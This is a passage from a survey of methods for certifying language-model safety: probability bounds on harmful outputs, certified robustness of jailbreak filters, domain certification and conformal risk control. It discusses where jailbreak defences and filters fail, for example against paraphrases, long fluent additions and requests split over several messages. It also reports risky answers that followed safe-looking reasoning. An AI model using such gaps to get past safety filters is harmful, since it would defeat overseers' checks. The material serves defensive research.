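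| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A prompt took about two minutes. Nearly half of the code prompts remained undecided, even though the answers had at most 32 tokens and each prompt was allowed 2,500 forward passes.

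The baseline was a verifier that samples complete answers and adds up the probabilities of the different ones it finds. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts for code and 7.6 times as many for toxicity. For Llama-3.3-70B, it certified 279 toxicity prompts as risky, compared with 34 for the baseline. Toxic continuations can take many forms, each with a tiny probability, so adding them one at a time barely tightens the bounds.

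Sampling answers and counting the toxic ones would do much better than this baseline. With 2,500 forward passes, a model can generate about 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 20 of those were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson method would show with more than 99.9% confidence that the rate is above 10%. BEAVER's advantage over counting is that its result is certain and the same on every run.

BEAVER also needs a lot of computation to prove that bad answers are very rare. To prove a bound of one in a million, it must resolve all but a millionth of the probability. In these tests, it saved memory by discarding up to 1% of the probability at each expansion and counting that as unresolved, so it could almost never have reached such a bound.

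The bounds can be tight when answers are short and predictable. In an earlier version of the evaluation, models had to write a formula that solves a school mathematics problem. BEAVER put Llama-3.3-70B's average probability of a correct formula between 43.5% and 45.4%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's between 40.4% and 42.6%. The ranges don't overlap, so Llama is certainly better on those problems.

### Searching for rare bad answers

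A verifier can ignore good answers if the aim is only to prove that a bad one can happen. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful answers. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and record the model's internal activations for each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours probable texts whose activations are close to this direction, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful texts it finds.

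The total is a sound lower bound even if the direction is useless, because the direction only guides the search. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a sample of 1,000 tokens contained nothing harmful and gave a range of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful answer. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. If that were the true value, a service answering this request ten times a second would produce a harmful answer about once every three days.

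For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a different request, the lower bound was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one harmful answer in about 140,000 years at the same pace. The method gives no upper bound, so the true probability could be much higher, and the method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Suresh and colleagues built their own version of the method and found that it also certified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER.

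### Model checking and automata

*Probabilistic model checking* is an older technique for analyzing systems that move between states at random. LLMchecker, a tool by Gross and colleagues, treats each partial text as a state and each token as a transition. At each state, it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum, and sends the rest to a single dead-end state. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability that a property holds in this reduced system.

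Users write properties in a logic called PCTL, which has operators for "eventually" and "always". For example, they can ask how likely a text is to eventually favour male terms, or to stay readable at every step.

Gross and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the opening "The player won because" and allowed five more tokens. At each step they followed 15 tokens, or fewer if fewer held 80% of the probability. This produced about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. The text favoured male terms with probability 3.65% and female terms with probability 0.3%. But the continuations they followed may cover only about a third of the total probability, so 3.65% is a lower bound for Mistral itself.

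The missing texts sometimes make little difference. With Gemma-2B and two more tokens, following at most nine tokens per step gave 0.4% from 499 states, while effectively removing that limit gave 0.5% from 9,637 states.

An automaton can describe a set of answers too large to list. *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* (Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco, 2026) uses one to describe the permitted ways of writing a number, then adds up the probabilities of the matching outputs. When asked for a number between −1 and 1, with its default decoding settings and at most four tokens, Qwen3-4B gave a number in that range with probability about 0.5, but a negative number with probability zero. When asked for a positive integer, it gave an output containing a decimal point with probability 0.22.

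They also tried to learn an automaton for everything a model could output. The learning program proposes an automaton and tests it on random strings, which gives a PAC guarantee. For several models, the automaton passed with ε and δ both at 0.001 but wrongly accepted strings that weren't valid numbers. For one of these models, a tenfold stricter test led to the correct automaton, but learning took seven minutes instead of 40 seconds.

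In another test, a model could produce fewer than 100 different outputs. The random strings included none of them, so an automaton that accepted nothing passed the test. The guarantee applied to the strings the tester drew, which were very different from the model's outputs.

### From one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt may not hold if the prompt is slightly reworded. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with other words and found that male terms were much more probable with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock". One remedy is to certify a *distribution* of prompts, which requires specifying exactly how to draw them at random.

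Isha Chaudhary and colleagues developed such certificates in 2024, including QuaCer for how well models understand given facts and LLMCert for bias. The basic method is to draw prompts, check the model's answers and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. The method needs only the answers, so it also works for models available only over the internet.

The result is a marginal guarantee over prompts and answers together, so it can hold even if some prompts nearly always fail. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives an example with ten requests and 50 random jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's safety training) for each. On average, the probability that Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave a safe answer was between 52% and 76%. The probability was at most 21% for three of the requests and at least 54% for each of the other seven.

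BEAVER can reveal such prompts because it bounds the risk of each sampled prompt before any statistical analysis. With 95% confidence, all five models in the revised evaluation leak a listed email address more than 10% of the time on at least 42% of the privacy prompts in the distribution. At least 14% of the toxicity prompts are risky for Qwen3-4B.

The 14% comes from 54 risky prompts out of 300 and counts the 104 undecided ones as not risky. An upper bound has to count them all as risky, which gives about 58%. The true share for Qwen3-4B could be anywhere between these figures. More prompts would narrow the range only slightly, and narrowing it further would take more work on each undecided prompt.

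### Access, checkers and answer length

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. Developers can use it on their own models before release. The results in the revised evaluation hold only for sampling at temperature 1.

The checker also only approximates the property it tests for. The insecure-code checker looks for known patterns, because no program can decide in general whether code is secure. The privacy checker looks for 3,294 addresses from the archive of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Each prompt contains five other people's names and addresses from the same domain, so a model may guess the right address from the pattern without having memorised it. Nazeri and colleagues' checkers mostly look for a few forbidden words, and would count a refusal containing one of them as harmful.

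Answer length is probably the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9. After 66 tokens, even the most likely text has a probability below 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop before the end of any longer answer. It could still prove the prompt risky if violations appeared early, but it couldn't prove the prompt safe unless most answers were short. The tests avoided this problem by cutting answers off after 16 or 32 tokens and treating them as complete, so they would miss toxic text that began at the 33rd token.

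Reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, make this worse. Suresh and colleagues sampled the reasoning and used BEAVER only on the answer that followed, for ten prompts per task and 50 chains per prompt. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was risky in only 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. In the code task, when a chain's draft code passed the security checker, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed these risky answers.

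## Certified robustness to altered prompts

Users misspell words, and attackers add text on purpose, so a guarantee for one exact prompt is of limited use. A robustness certificate covers a prompt and all its small alterations. These are too many to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt has about 7 × 10¹⁹ versions in which three tokens differ.

Most of these certificates apply to a classifier, such as a filter that labels each prompt harmful or harmless before the online shop's assistant answers it. The *certified radius* is the largest number of changes for which the label provably stays the same.

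### Voting over masked copies

The usual method is *randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed for images in 2019. A simple version for text works like this:

1. Make many copies of the prompt. In each copy, keep each token with probability q and replace it with a blank otherwise.
2. Have the classifier label every copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker changes r tokens. Take a masked copy of the original prompt and a masked copy of the altered one, with blanks in the same places. If the blanks cover all r changed tokens, the two copies are identical and get the same label. This happens with probability (1 − q)ʳ. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, so

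change in any label's vote share ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ʳ

With q = 0.1, three changed tokens shift the vote share by at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If there are two labels, the winner needs more than half the votes, so a vote share above 0.771 certifies the label against any three changes. For twenty changed tokens the bound is 0.878, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 0.122 and no label can be certified. With q = 0.1, a label can be certified against at most six changes, because 0.9⁶ is just above one half and 0.9⁷ is just below it.

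A smaller q gives a larger radius but leaves fewer tokens visible to the classifier. With q = 0.01, a unanimous vote would certify robustness to 68 changes, but a 100-token prompt would have only one visible token on average.

The derivation assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies even to a model that one can only query over the internet. The true vote share is unknown, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound calculated from a sample of copies. Calculating this bound typically takes a thousand or more runs of the classifier per prompt.

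A certified label can also be wrong. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that smoothing's performance depends on how well the classifier handles the altered copies. If the classifier does badly on text full of blanks, so does the vote.

A filter can use a threshold lower than a majority, however. Suppose it flags a prompt when more than 1% of the votes are for "harmful". A prompt that starts with 90% of its votes for "harmful" then stays flagged after any twenty changes, because at least 2.2% of the votes are still for "harmful". But the filter also flags a harmless prompt if just over 1% of its masked copies look harmful.

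### Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM

Two jailbreak defences from 2023 came with proofs that assume the attacker adds a limited amount of text to a harmful request.

Erase-and-check, a method by Aounon Kumar and colleagues, runs a filter on the whole prompt and on versions with the last 1 to d tokens removed. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker appended at most d tokens, one version is the original request, so the addition can't hide it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) state the theorem that erase-and-check detects harmful prompts with such additions at least as often as the filter detects the same prompts without them. Kumar and colleagues certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for the two filters they used.

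With d = 20, this takes 21 runs of the filter. If the addition may be a single block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter must check about 1,800 versions, and if the added tokens may be scattered, it must check more than 10²⁰. Each extra version is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens.

SmoothLLM, which Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes along with other defences, changes random characters in N copies of the prompt. The language model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as a successful jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns an answer from the majority. The hope is that the random changes break the attacker's addition. If each copy gets a harmless answer with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

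Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. To calculate α, the original proof assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the addition have changed. The rest is counting how often random changes hit the addition k times.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters, k, but didn't drop to zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never falls below 1.3%.

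They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of the attacker's characters have been changed. For ε = 5%, the fitted curve gives k = 6. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random in each copy. In about 98% of copies, at least six of those 24 are the attacker's. Each copy gets a harmless answer with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and a vote over ten copies almost never fails.

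This certificate is more realistic, but ε comes from experiments with known attacks. A new attack that tolerates more changes to the prompt would have a larger ε, which nobody can measure before seeing the attack. Like red-teaming, the certificate therefore can't rule out the success of attacks that nobody has tried.

### Larger radii

Masking handles insertions poorly because one extra word at the start moves every later word to a new position. Deleting random tokens and closing the gaps avoids this problem, since two texts of different lengths can become the same shorter text. This makes it possible to certify a radius in *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

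*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves on earlier deletion methods, which used the same deletion rate for every text. A long review still makes sense after losing most of its words, but a short one may not. AdaptDel therefore uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts, so that about the same number of tokens remains in any text above a certain length. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because an attacker who adds a word also changes the deletion rate. For each possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, the certificate uses the worst classifier consistent with the observed votes.

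Huang and colleagues tested the method on reviews, spam and unreliable news, using RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, as the classifier. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered texts was at most two points lower. Each certificate required 4,000 samples.

They also report that the typical number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is only about five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of covered texts by a million or more.

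Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to make the altered copies easier to read. Their method keeps a fixed number s of the text's n words and replaces the others with synonyms instead of blanks. It then groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. For d changed words, the basic bound on the shift is

1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

which is the probability that at least one changed word is among those kept. With 20 words, two kept and three changed, it is 0.284, close to the figure for independent masking.

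These are the average certified radii, in words, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per text. RanMASK leaves the blanks empty, and SelfDenoise has a language model fill them.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

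CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, because looking up synonyms takes less time than running a language model.

The CluCERT radii are probably better read as estimates than as proven bounds. The proof holds only if the original and altered texts produce the same copy whenever the method replaces all the changed words. But the method chooses synonyms based on the words it replaces, so if an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", one copy may contain "considerate" and the other "courteous", and the classifier may treat them differently. Wang and colleagues also multiply the bound by a factor for how often such differences matter, which they estimate by assuming two events are independent. In addition, all three methods in the table first reduced each text to its most important words, and the radius counts changes to this shortened text, but a change to the full text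 could affect which words remain.

### Text with images

A caption and a picture that are each harmless can be hateful in combination, so a filter has to judge them together. Certifying the filter separately against changes to the text and changes to the image doesn't certify it against both at once. Suppose the "unsafe" label has 75% of the votes, and an attacker can shift up to 20 points by changing the caption and another 20 by changing the picture. Either change alone leaves "unsafe" with at least 55%, but both together could reduce it to 35%.

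*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate, which covers changes to a picture and its text together. The method adds random noise to the picture and replaces some of the text's tokens with random ones, then calculates the worst effect of both kinds of change at once. The paper tests the certificate on memes that the safety filter LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe only when picture and text were combined. On 100 examples for which at least one method could certify something, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate.

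When the attacker could replace any tokens instead of only appending some, the joint certificate covered an average of 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues attribute this low average to the prompts, because changing one or two words in them often switches the filter's decision.

The default procedure took 10,000 runs of the filter and about 500 seconds per example on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A quicker version took 44 seconds and gave smaller radii. The filter flags an example if more than 0.0046% of the votes are for "unsafe". The certificate guarantees only that the share of "unsafe" votes stays above this threshold, so it could hold even if 99.99% of the noisy copies looked safe.

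Smoothing can also cover a model's written answers if something sorts them into classes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, show a model many noisy versions of a picture with the same text prompt, and have a second model judge whether each answer is harmful. If a share p of the answers is harmless and the noise has standard deviation σ, the majority stays harmless for every change to the picture up to the radius

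R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.64 spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour picture is smaller than one of the 255 steps of brightness.

The judge makes mistakes, so the proof has to allow for them. If it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate ε, and labels a share s as harmless, the true share is

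p = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For s = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.944. Ignoring the judge's mistakes is therefore safe if s is above one half and ε is below it, but only when the two error rates are equal. If 43% of answers are harmless, a judge that misses 30% of harmful answers and makes no other mistakes would label 60% of answers harmless, and the certificate would be wrong.

Seferis and colleagues also studied how many samples are necessary. For the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6, 100 samples gave about 60% of the certified radius from 1,000 samples and took 2.8 seconds instead of 38 on four GPUs. They did not alter the text prompt, and they describe finding suitable noise for text as an open problem.

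### What edit distance misses

Texts that are close in edit distance can mean opposite things, unlike pictures that are close in pixel values, which usually look alike. "Cancel my order" and "Don't cancel my order" differ by one word, and a certificate that guarantees both the same label would be a fault in the shop's assistant. Conversely, "Has my parcel left?" and "I'd like to know whether you have shipped my order yet" mean much the same but share almost no words. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

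The certificates therefore leave out several ordinary ways of altering a prompt:

- A paraphrase can replace nearly every token, which is far outside a radius of three or four.
- A long addition, such as a story or a pasted document, may contain hundreds of tokens.
- In a conversation, a harmful request may be spread over several messages, each of them harmless by itself.

The older defences have the same problem. Erase-and-check works only if erasing the added text leaves a prompt that the filter recognises as harmful. If the harm is in the meaning of the whole text, there may be no such prompt. Pratap and colleagues tested defences on fluent prompts of this kind and found that the defences failed because the prompts violated their assumptions.

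One could instead define the alterations by meaning. Zhou and colleagues do this for random changes of layout, typing errors and similar variations that a human reader would ignore. Take a set of m prompts and one of the scores from which the model picks its answer. With probability at least 1 − φ, random alterations shift the score for every prompt by less than

C + √(Vm/φ)

where C bounds the average shift and V its variance. They reduce C by measuring the average shift and subtracting a correction, which takes no repeated queries when the model is in use. The second term can be very large, though. For 100 prompts and φ = 0.05, it is about 45 standard deviations. Stronger assumptions about the model give a different bound, but all these results concern random alterations, and an attacker would choose the worst one.

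### A bound for every prompt

Domain certification avoids the question of distance by covering all prompts at once. Emde and colleagues, whose every-prompt certificates bound the probability of a given answer, obtain them by comparing the main model L with a small guide model G. They train G from scratch on text from the intended domain, such as medical questions and answers. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

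1. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. G calculates the probability G(y) of the same answer without seeing the prompt.
3. VALID accepts the answer if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold that the deployer chooses.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total. If VALID rejects every attempt, the system declines to answer.

Call the whole system M. For every prompt x,

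M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test in step 3, M never returns it. If y passes, L proposes it with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y) at each attempt. There are at most T attempts, so M returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so paraphrases, long additions and earlier messages can't change it, since they are all part of x.

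Suppose the shop's assistant uses VALID with k = 2 and T = 1, so L's probability may be up to four times G's per token. In a ten-token answer about a parcel, L gives each token a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05. The ratio is two, so the answer passes. In a ten-token answer about tax fraud, L again gives each token 0.1, but G gives it only 0.01. The ratio is ten, so VALID rejects the answer. The bound for the tax answer is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

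An attack that makes the tax answer more probable under L only makes it fail by a wider margin. The answer just passes at a probability of 0.04 per token, so the highest total probability an attacker can achieve is 0.04¹⁰, the same 10⁻¹⁴.

The threshold grows exponentially with the length of the answer because the difference between the models does too. In a good answer of 100 tokens, a factor of two per token multiplies to 2¹⁰⁰, so a fixed threshold would reject nearly all long answers.

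Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide of 184 million parameters. Questions on other topics, such as geography, supplied the forbidden answers. The system's score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell as the certificate became stricter:

| Largest bound for any forbidden answer in the test set | Score |
|---|---|
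| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The score falls because VALID also rejects good answers. With a bound of 10⁻⁵, it rejected about 15% of the answers in the medical domain. A busy service needs a bound of around 10⁻⁹, which is near the end of the table with the lowest scores. Allowing more attempts recovers some good answers, and ten attempts weaken the bound only tenfold. The guide adds little computation because it is much smaller than the main model.

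These figures bound each forbidden answer separately. Adding up the inequality over all forbidden answers of length N gives a bound on their total:

total probability ≤ 2^(kN) × T × (G's total probability for those answers)

For ten tokens and k = 2, the first factor is about a million. For 100 tokens it is about 10⁶⁰, so the bound rules nothing out unless G gives the forbidden answers a total probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. Nobody could establish this by sampling from G.

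The proof is possible because the guide does not see the prompt, but this also limits what VALID can catch. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, but VALID would accept it just as readily if the question were how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the guide can detect when an answer is about showering.

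A small guide also can't reliably distinguish a true sentence from a similar false one. VALID might accept either "You can return this within 30 days" or "You can't return this within 30 days", because both are typical of a shop.

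## Conformal prediction and risk control for factual and safe answers

*Conformal prediction* can limit how often an assistant gets its facts wrong, which a guide model like VALID's can't do. It uses a sample of past answers that people have checked to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new answers below a chosen target. The guarantee holds only on average. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

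### A threshold from 99 questions

The usual version is *split* conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the model's training data. Suppose the online shop's assistant sorts customers' questions into ten categories, such as "delivery" and "refund". It may return a short list of categories, which should include the right one at least 90% of the time.

1. An employee labels 99 past questions with the right category.
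2. For each question, software computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave the right category.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose this is 0.8.
4. For a new question, it lists every category with a score of at most 0.8, meaning every category that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

The list contains the right category whenever that category's score is no higher than the threshold. If the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 questions' scores (ignoring ties). So it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, it can't exceed the threshold.

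The proof doesn't assume that the model is good. A poor model produces longer lists, but they contain the right category just as often.

For n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, give the standard bounds:

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

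*Coverage* is the probability that the list contains the right category. For 99 questions and a target error rate of 10%, coverage is between 90% and 91%. The range allows for rounding the threshold's rank up to a whole number. With 100 questions, for example, the threshold is the 91st smallest score and coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

These figures are also averages over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the distribution of the actual coverage from a single set, which for 99 questions is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points. About 6% of shops that followed this procedure would have coverage below 85%. Reducing the standard deviation to one percentage point takes about 900 questions.

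### Sets that contain a correct answer

An open question has too many possible answers to list, but a program can sample several from the model. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) calibrate one rule for when to stop sampling and another for which answers to discard, so that the remaining set contains an acceptable answer at the chosen rate.

If the model can't answer a question at all, drawing more answers doesn't help. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, therefore set a maximum number of draws. SAFER looks for the smallest number at which, by the Clopper–Pearson method, at most a share α of questions would have no acceptable answer. If even the maximum isn't enough, SAFER abstains. Otherwise it removes uncertain answers, with a threshold that loses every acceptable answer for at most a share β of the questions that had one. The total error is then at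 most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

With both targets at 5%, the limit on total error is 9.75%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, five models had average errors between 7.7% and 8.9%. SAFER also claims that the limit holds with a given confidence for a single calibration set, which seems too strong because the β guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

Separate guarantees for the stages of a system don't automatically cover the whole system. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) deals with this problem in systems that pass hard questions from a small model to a larger one.

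A customer who receives five answers must still work out which one is right. For most uses, a single answer with the doubtful parts removed would be better.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this approach, called *conformal factuality*. Suppose the assistant writes: "Your parcel left on Monday. It will arrive on Wednesday. You can return it within 60 days." A language model splits the answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score, say 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4.

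To calibrate the threshold, people mark the false claims in a sample of answers. The lowest threshold that works for an answer is the highest confidence score among its false claims, because only true claims score above it. With 99 answers and a 10% target, the software takes the 90th smallest of these thresholds. If the result is 0.7, it deletes the claim about returns and keeps the other two.

For GPT-4, the method raised the share of completely correct answers from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on questions from a search engine, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. It kept most of the original claims. An answer counts as correct if a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, supports it, so the guarantee depends on the reference and on whoever judges the support.

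### Risk control

*Conformal risk control* extends the idea from a missing answer to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only grow as the threshold λ becomes more lenient. Given the calibration losses L₁ to Lₙ, the rule is to choose the largest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new case fails. With 99 cases and a 10% target, the rule permits at most nine failures. If the new case also failed at this threshold, it would be one of at most ten failures among 100 cases, and by exchangeability the chance of that is at most 10%. A 1% target requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99, none may fail.

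*CORA* (2026) applies this rule to an agent that operates a phone. The agent carries out a proposed action if the action's estimated risk is below the threshold, and the loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action. The rule therefore limits the share of proposed actions that are harmful and carried out. If the agent carries out only a tenth of its proposed actions, a 1% limit allows up to 10% of the actions it carries out to be harmful.

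*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to step-by-step reasoning. Its method, CROP, scores each step for risk and keeps all steps before the first one whose score exceeds the threshold. The loss is 1 if the kept steps contain an error.

In one example, somebody has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model correctly counts 90 cards at the start and 32 remaining water cards, but then gives the new total as 104 because it doesn't subtract the 8 lost cards. That step's score of 0.473 exceeds the threshold of 0.156, so CROP keeps only the two correct steps. Another model continues from those steps and gets the correct total, 96, and the correct share of water cards, 33%.

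Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six datasets with labelled steps. The main test used two of these, arithmetic and GSM8K, with 2,819 reasoning traces and a 5% error target. CROP kept 97.2% of the arithmetic steps and 81.6% of the GSM8K steps. A method that accepts or rejects whole traces kept 95.8% and 77.9%.

The small difference in steps kept can affect the final answer. When the DeepSeek model continued from CROP's arithmetic prefixes, it answered 85.0% correctly, compared with 78.8% for the best alternative. CROP beat every alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, but Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with CROP on both datasets. Llama models had written the original traces, so Llama 3.1 may have tended to repeat their mistakes.

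### When risk control can certify answers

A system can also withhold whole answers when their confidence scores are too low, and guarantee that at most a share α of the answers it releases are wrong. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) examines when this guarantee is possible.

Suppose 28% of an assistant's answers are wrong and the target is 10%. Even a perfect score, which always identifies the wrong answers, must withhold 20 of every 100 answers, leaving 8 wrong ones among 80. In general, let μ be the average loss without withholding anything, M the largest possible loss and p the share of answers released. The released answers contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most M(1 − p). Therefore

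μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), so the share withheld is at least (μ − α) / (M − α)

No method can do better, however much calibration data it has. These are the minimum shares for a 10% target, with μ averaged over five models:

| Task | Average loss | Minimum share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting JSON fields | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities questions (MMLU) | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
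| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Search-engine questions (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

A better model lowers the minimum. On CoNLL, the minimum is 35.6% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 15.6% for one with 72 billion.

A certificate also needs a margin for sampling error. The simplest margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n released calibration answers. For 400 answers and δ = 0.1, it is 6.1 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed error rate below 3.9%.

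Kotte also tests a tighter method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets, one answer at a time, that the error rate is below α. If the rate is α or higher, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching €10 is at most 10%. Reaching €10 therefore certifies the threshold with δ = 0.1.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target, using six open-weight models and targets of up to 20%. Hoeffding's method certified 51 of them and the betting method certified 80. Over five random splits of the data, the betting method issued 409 certificates, of which only one failed on the test cases. Nearly all the certified combinations were on tasks where the loss varied little, mainly JSON extraction. Of the 628 combinations with a more variable loss, the betting method certified only eight.

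Kotte attributes the low numbers to the models' high error rates, but the minimum only partly explains those numbers. On CoNLL, it would still allow the system to release more than 70% of its answers. The confidence scores must account for much of the rest. The best general-purpose score, which measures how often repeated answers agree, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one between 60% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance.

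### A guardrail that works while the model writes

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies similar statistics to harmful text. After each claim, a guardrail model estimates how likely the text so far is to be unsafe. If the risk is too high, the software deletes the claim and the language model writes another. After too many failures, the software randomly alters the language model's stored internal values to help it find a different continuation.

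To bound the risk, Kang and colleagues run the whole system on calibration prompts and average the guardrail's risk scores. If the average over 200 prompts is 5%, one of their two formulas gives an upper bound of about 9.7% with 95% confidence. The bound applies to the average risk over similar prompts, not to the risk of each prompt.

The tests of C-SafeGen used two Llama models and two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the models' safety training. Every setting certified for a 10% risk stayed below that level, and C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the six methods compared. It took less than 5 seconds per answer when it stored the guardrail's earlier computations, while choosing the safest of ten complete answers took more than 40 seconds.

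According to a separate theorem, deleting and rewriting claims, without the random alterations, produces the same distribution of answers as conditioning the model on the guardrail's approval. This can't be true in general, because the software replaces only the latest claim. An opening that rarely leads to approved text therefore stays as common as before, as it does with masking. The risk bound is unaffected, because it is based on the system's actual output.

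### Groups that the average hides

All these guarantees are marginal, so the shop's assistant could still be wrong in 40% of its answers to Polish customers. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that after claim deletion, answers about under-represented subjects were substantially less likely to be correct. With CROP, the risk also tended to be higher for harder problems and the longest traces.

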